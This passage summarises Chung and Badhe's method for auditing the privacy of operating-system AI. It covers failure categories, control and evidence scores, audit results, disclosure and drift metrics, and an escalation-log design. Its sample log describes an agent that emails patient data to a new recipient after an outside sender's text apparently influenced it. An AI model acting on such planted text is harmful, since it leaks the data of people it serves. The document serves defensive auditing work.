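*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, June 2026, since revised) proposes a method for auditing AI that is part of an operating system. The auditor begins by drawing a feature boundary around one capability or task, including its data sources, model calls, memory, tools, routes, logs and updates. If a route leads outside the boundary, the auditor records it as adjacent and must assess it separately before making any claim about the whole task. A company therefore can't make an assistant look safer by leaving the cloud service it uses out of the audit.

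The auditor then looks for six kinds of privacy failure:

- Access expansion: the assistant uses sources that the task doesn't call for.
- Context collapse: information from one part of a person's life affects another.
- Inference amplification: the assistant works out a sensitive fact that no source stated.
- Persistence and secondary use: data remains available after the task.
- Actionable disclosure: the agent takes an action under the influence of information that should have had no bearing on it.
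- Governance drift: sources, retention, routes or permissions change after the review.

Chung and Badhe don't count escalation as a seventh kind of failure, because it can contribute to any of the six.

They score controls in five areas, from 0 (absent) to 3 (robust), and grade the evidence separately, from E1 to E4. E1 is a policy statement, E2 a documented design or a configuration that outsiders can inspect, E3 a record of the system running or a completed evaluation, and E4 a full set of tests, including repeats after updates. A score of 0 requires evidence that the control is missing. If the documents are inconclusive, the result is "undetermined".

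Chung and Badhe applied the method to Apple's and Google's interfaces for on-device models, to PCC, and to Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves and indexes images of the user's screen.

| Component | Limits on data use | Separation of contexts | Memory and retention | Tools and fallback | Accountability and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models, 2025 on-device version | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
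| PCC, single request | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The tools and fallback column covers whether users receive notice and whether anything controls what the system sends or does. It remained undetermined for all four components. For PCC, there was no specification of what Apple tells the user when a request goes to the server. Apple's own documents don't describe a notice either, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

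Equal scores can also reflect different protections. PCC gets 2 for retention because its design keeps nothing from a single request, while Recall gets 2 because Microsoft lists what it stores and for how long. The PCC score doesn't cover Apple's newer agent for longer conversations, which keeps an encrypted cache between turns that PCC can't read without keys from the user's device.

Chung and Badhe based their audit only on public documents and ran no tests on devices. Documents alone can't justify a 3, and companies rarely publish proof that a control is missing, so nearly every score is 1, 2 or undetermined. Even the strongest evidence they found, EY's examination in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), earned E3 only for how Apple prepares its servers.

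Both researchers work for Google, which makes one of the four components. The audit leaves out Google's Private AI Compute, and they acknowledge that this weakens comparisons between companies. One of them and a Google colleague scored the components separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those items were in columns where every component had the same result. The one disagreement was about Google's AICore, and they adopted the colleague's more cautious answer.

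The choice of components is a larger limitation for split agents. The assessment covered the 2025 version of the Apple framework, which couldn't escalate to PCC, and it didn't cover any complete assistant.

### Measuring disclosed routes and unreviewed changes

Chung and Badhe also specify measures for future tests on real devices. The boundary-disclosure rate is:

BDR = transfers that an observer can account for ÷ all transfers that occurred

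Here, "transfer" means an escalation, a fallback, or a report that software sends to its maker. To account for a transfer, the observer needs to know where the data went, what type of data it was, the stated retention period, and who was notified and when.

Suppose the clinic's computers make 200 transfers in a test week, 150 because the router chose the cloud and 50 because the local model failed. The log has full details for all 150 of the router's escalations but only 20 of the fallbacks. That is 85 per cent of all transfers but only 40 per cent of fallbacks, so an auditor should calculate the rate separately for each cause. If staff were notified of only 60 transfers, the notice rate is 30 per cent. Chung and Badhe treat logs and notices separately because a transfer can be visible to an auditor and still surprise the user.

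The clinic has to count the 200 transfers independently of the log, for example at its firewall. If it also took the total from the log, the total would omit the 30 missing fallbacks and the rate would be 170/170, or 100%.

The measure for changes is called governance drift:

GDR = important changes that nobody reviewed ÷ all important changes

If the app's model, routes and permissions change eight times in three months and the clinic reviews six of the changes, the rate of unreviewed changes is 2/8, or 25 per cent. A small menu change counts as much as a new overseas provider if both are classed as important. Chung and Badhe partly compensate for this by treating any unreviewed important change as a failure, whatever the rate.

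### What an escalation log should contain

A useful log lets an investigator follow one task across both machines without reading the user's data. For the message to the false laboratory, it might contain:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 481, step 3 | The order of events |
| Reason for escalation | Local model timed out | Whether the router or a fallback sent the data |
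| Destination and model | Provider B, version 5.2 | Who received the data |
| Types of data | Redacted email, 6 kilobytes | What the provider could have learned |
| Source | Outside sender | Whether a stranger's text could have affected the action |
| Software and policy versions | App 4.1, clinic policy 7 | Whether a recent change was involved |
| Notice and approval | None shown, none requested | What the receptionist could have known |
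| Action | Email with patient data to a new recipient | What the agent did |
| Gate's decision and result | Allowed, sent | Which check failed |

The log should also distinguish between a tool that runs on the clinic's computer, an outside service, and another model inside the provider's cloud. Chung and Badhe treat these as separate boundaries because each involves different recipients and authority.

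Even without any message text, such a log can reveal a lot. Regular escalations from a fertility app are sensitive whatever the messages contain. Chung and Badhe suggest replacing each recipient's name with a code:

code = HMAC(secret key, recipient and period)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes data with a secret key. An ordinary fingerprint would be too weak, because anyone with a list of email addresses could calculate each one's fingerprint and look for matches. With HMAC they would also need the key. If the clinic's software changes the key every month, an analyst can notice that several computers contacted the same new recipient in October, but can't follow that recipient into November. Changing the key also hides attacks that proceed slowly over several months, so Chung and Badhe allow longer comparisons with separate approval.

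The design also leaves small groups out of combined reports, since a count for three people can identify one of them. This suits a company with thousands of computers, but in a clinic with three, every report would be blank and someone would have to inspect the log itself. The design marks missing observations, so a computer that stops reporting doesn't look safe.

Some disputes can't be settled without the original text. The computer can keep an encrypted copy outside the log for a short period, perhaps 30 days, and put a fingerprint of the copy in the log to show whether anyone has altered it. An investigator would then open only the task in question, and a separate record would show who opened it. Whoever holds the key can still misuse it. Chung and Badhe warn that administrators may read employees' records, and that abusers may search the assistant history of people who share a device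 with them.

At home, the user should hold the key to the log and be able to delete it. Apple's exportable report avoids collecting a history by default, but it won't cover a strange message that a tenant discovers before turning reporting on. A clinic can avoid that gap by requiring logging on its own computers, while telling staff what the log contains and giving the key to someone other than their manager.
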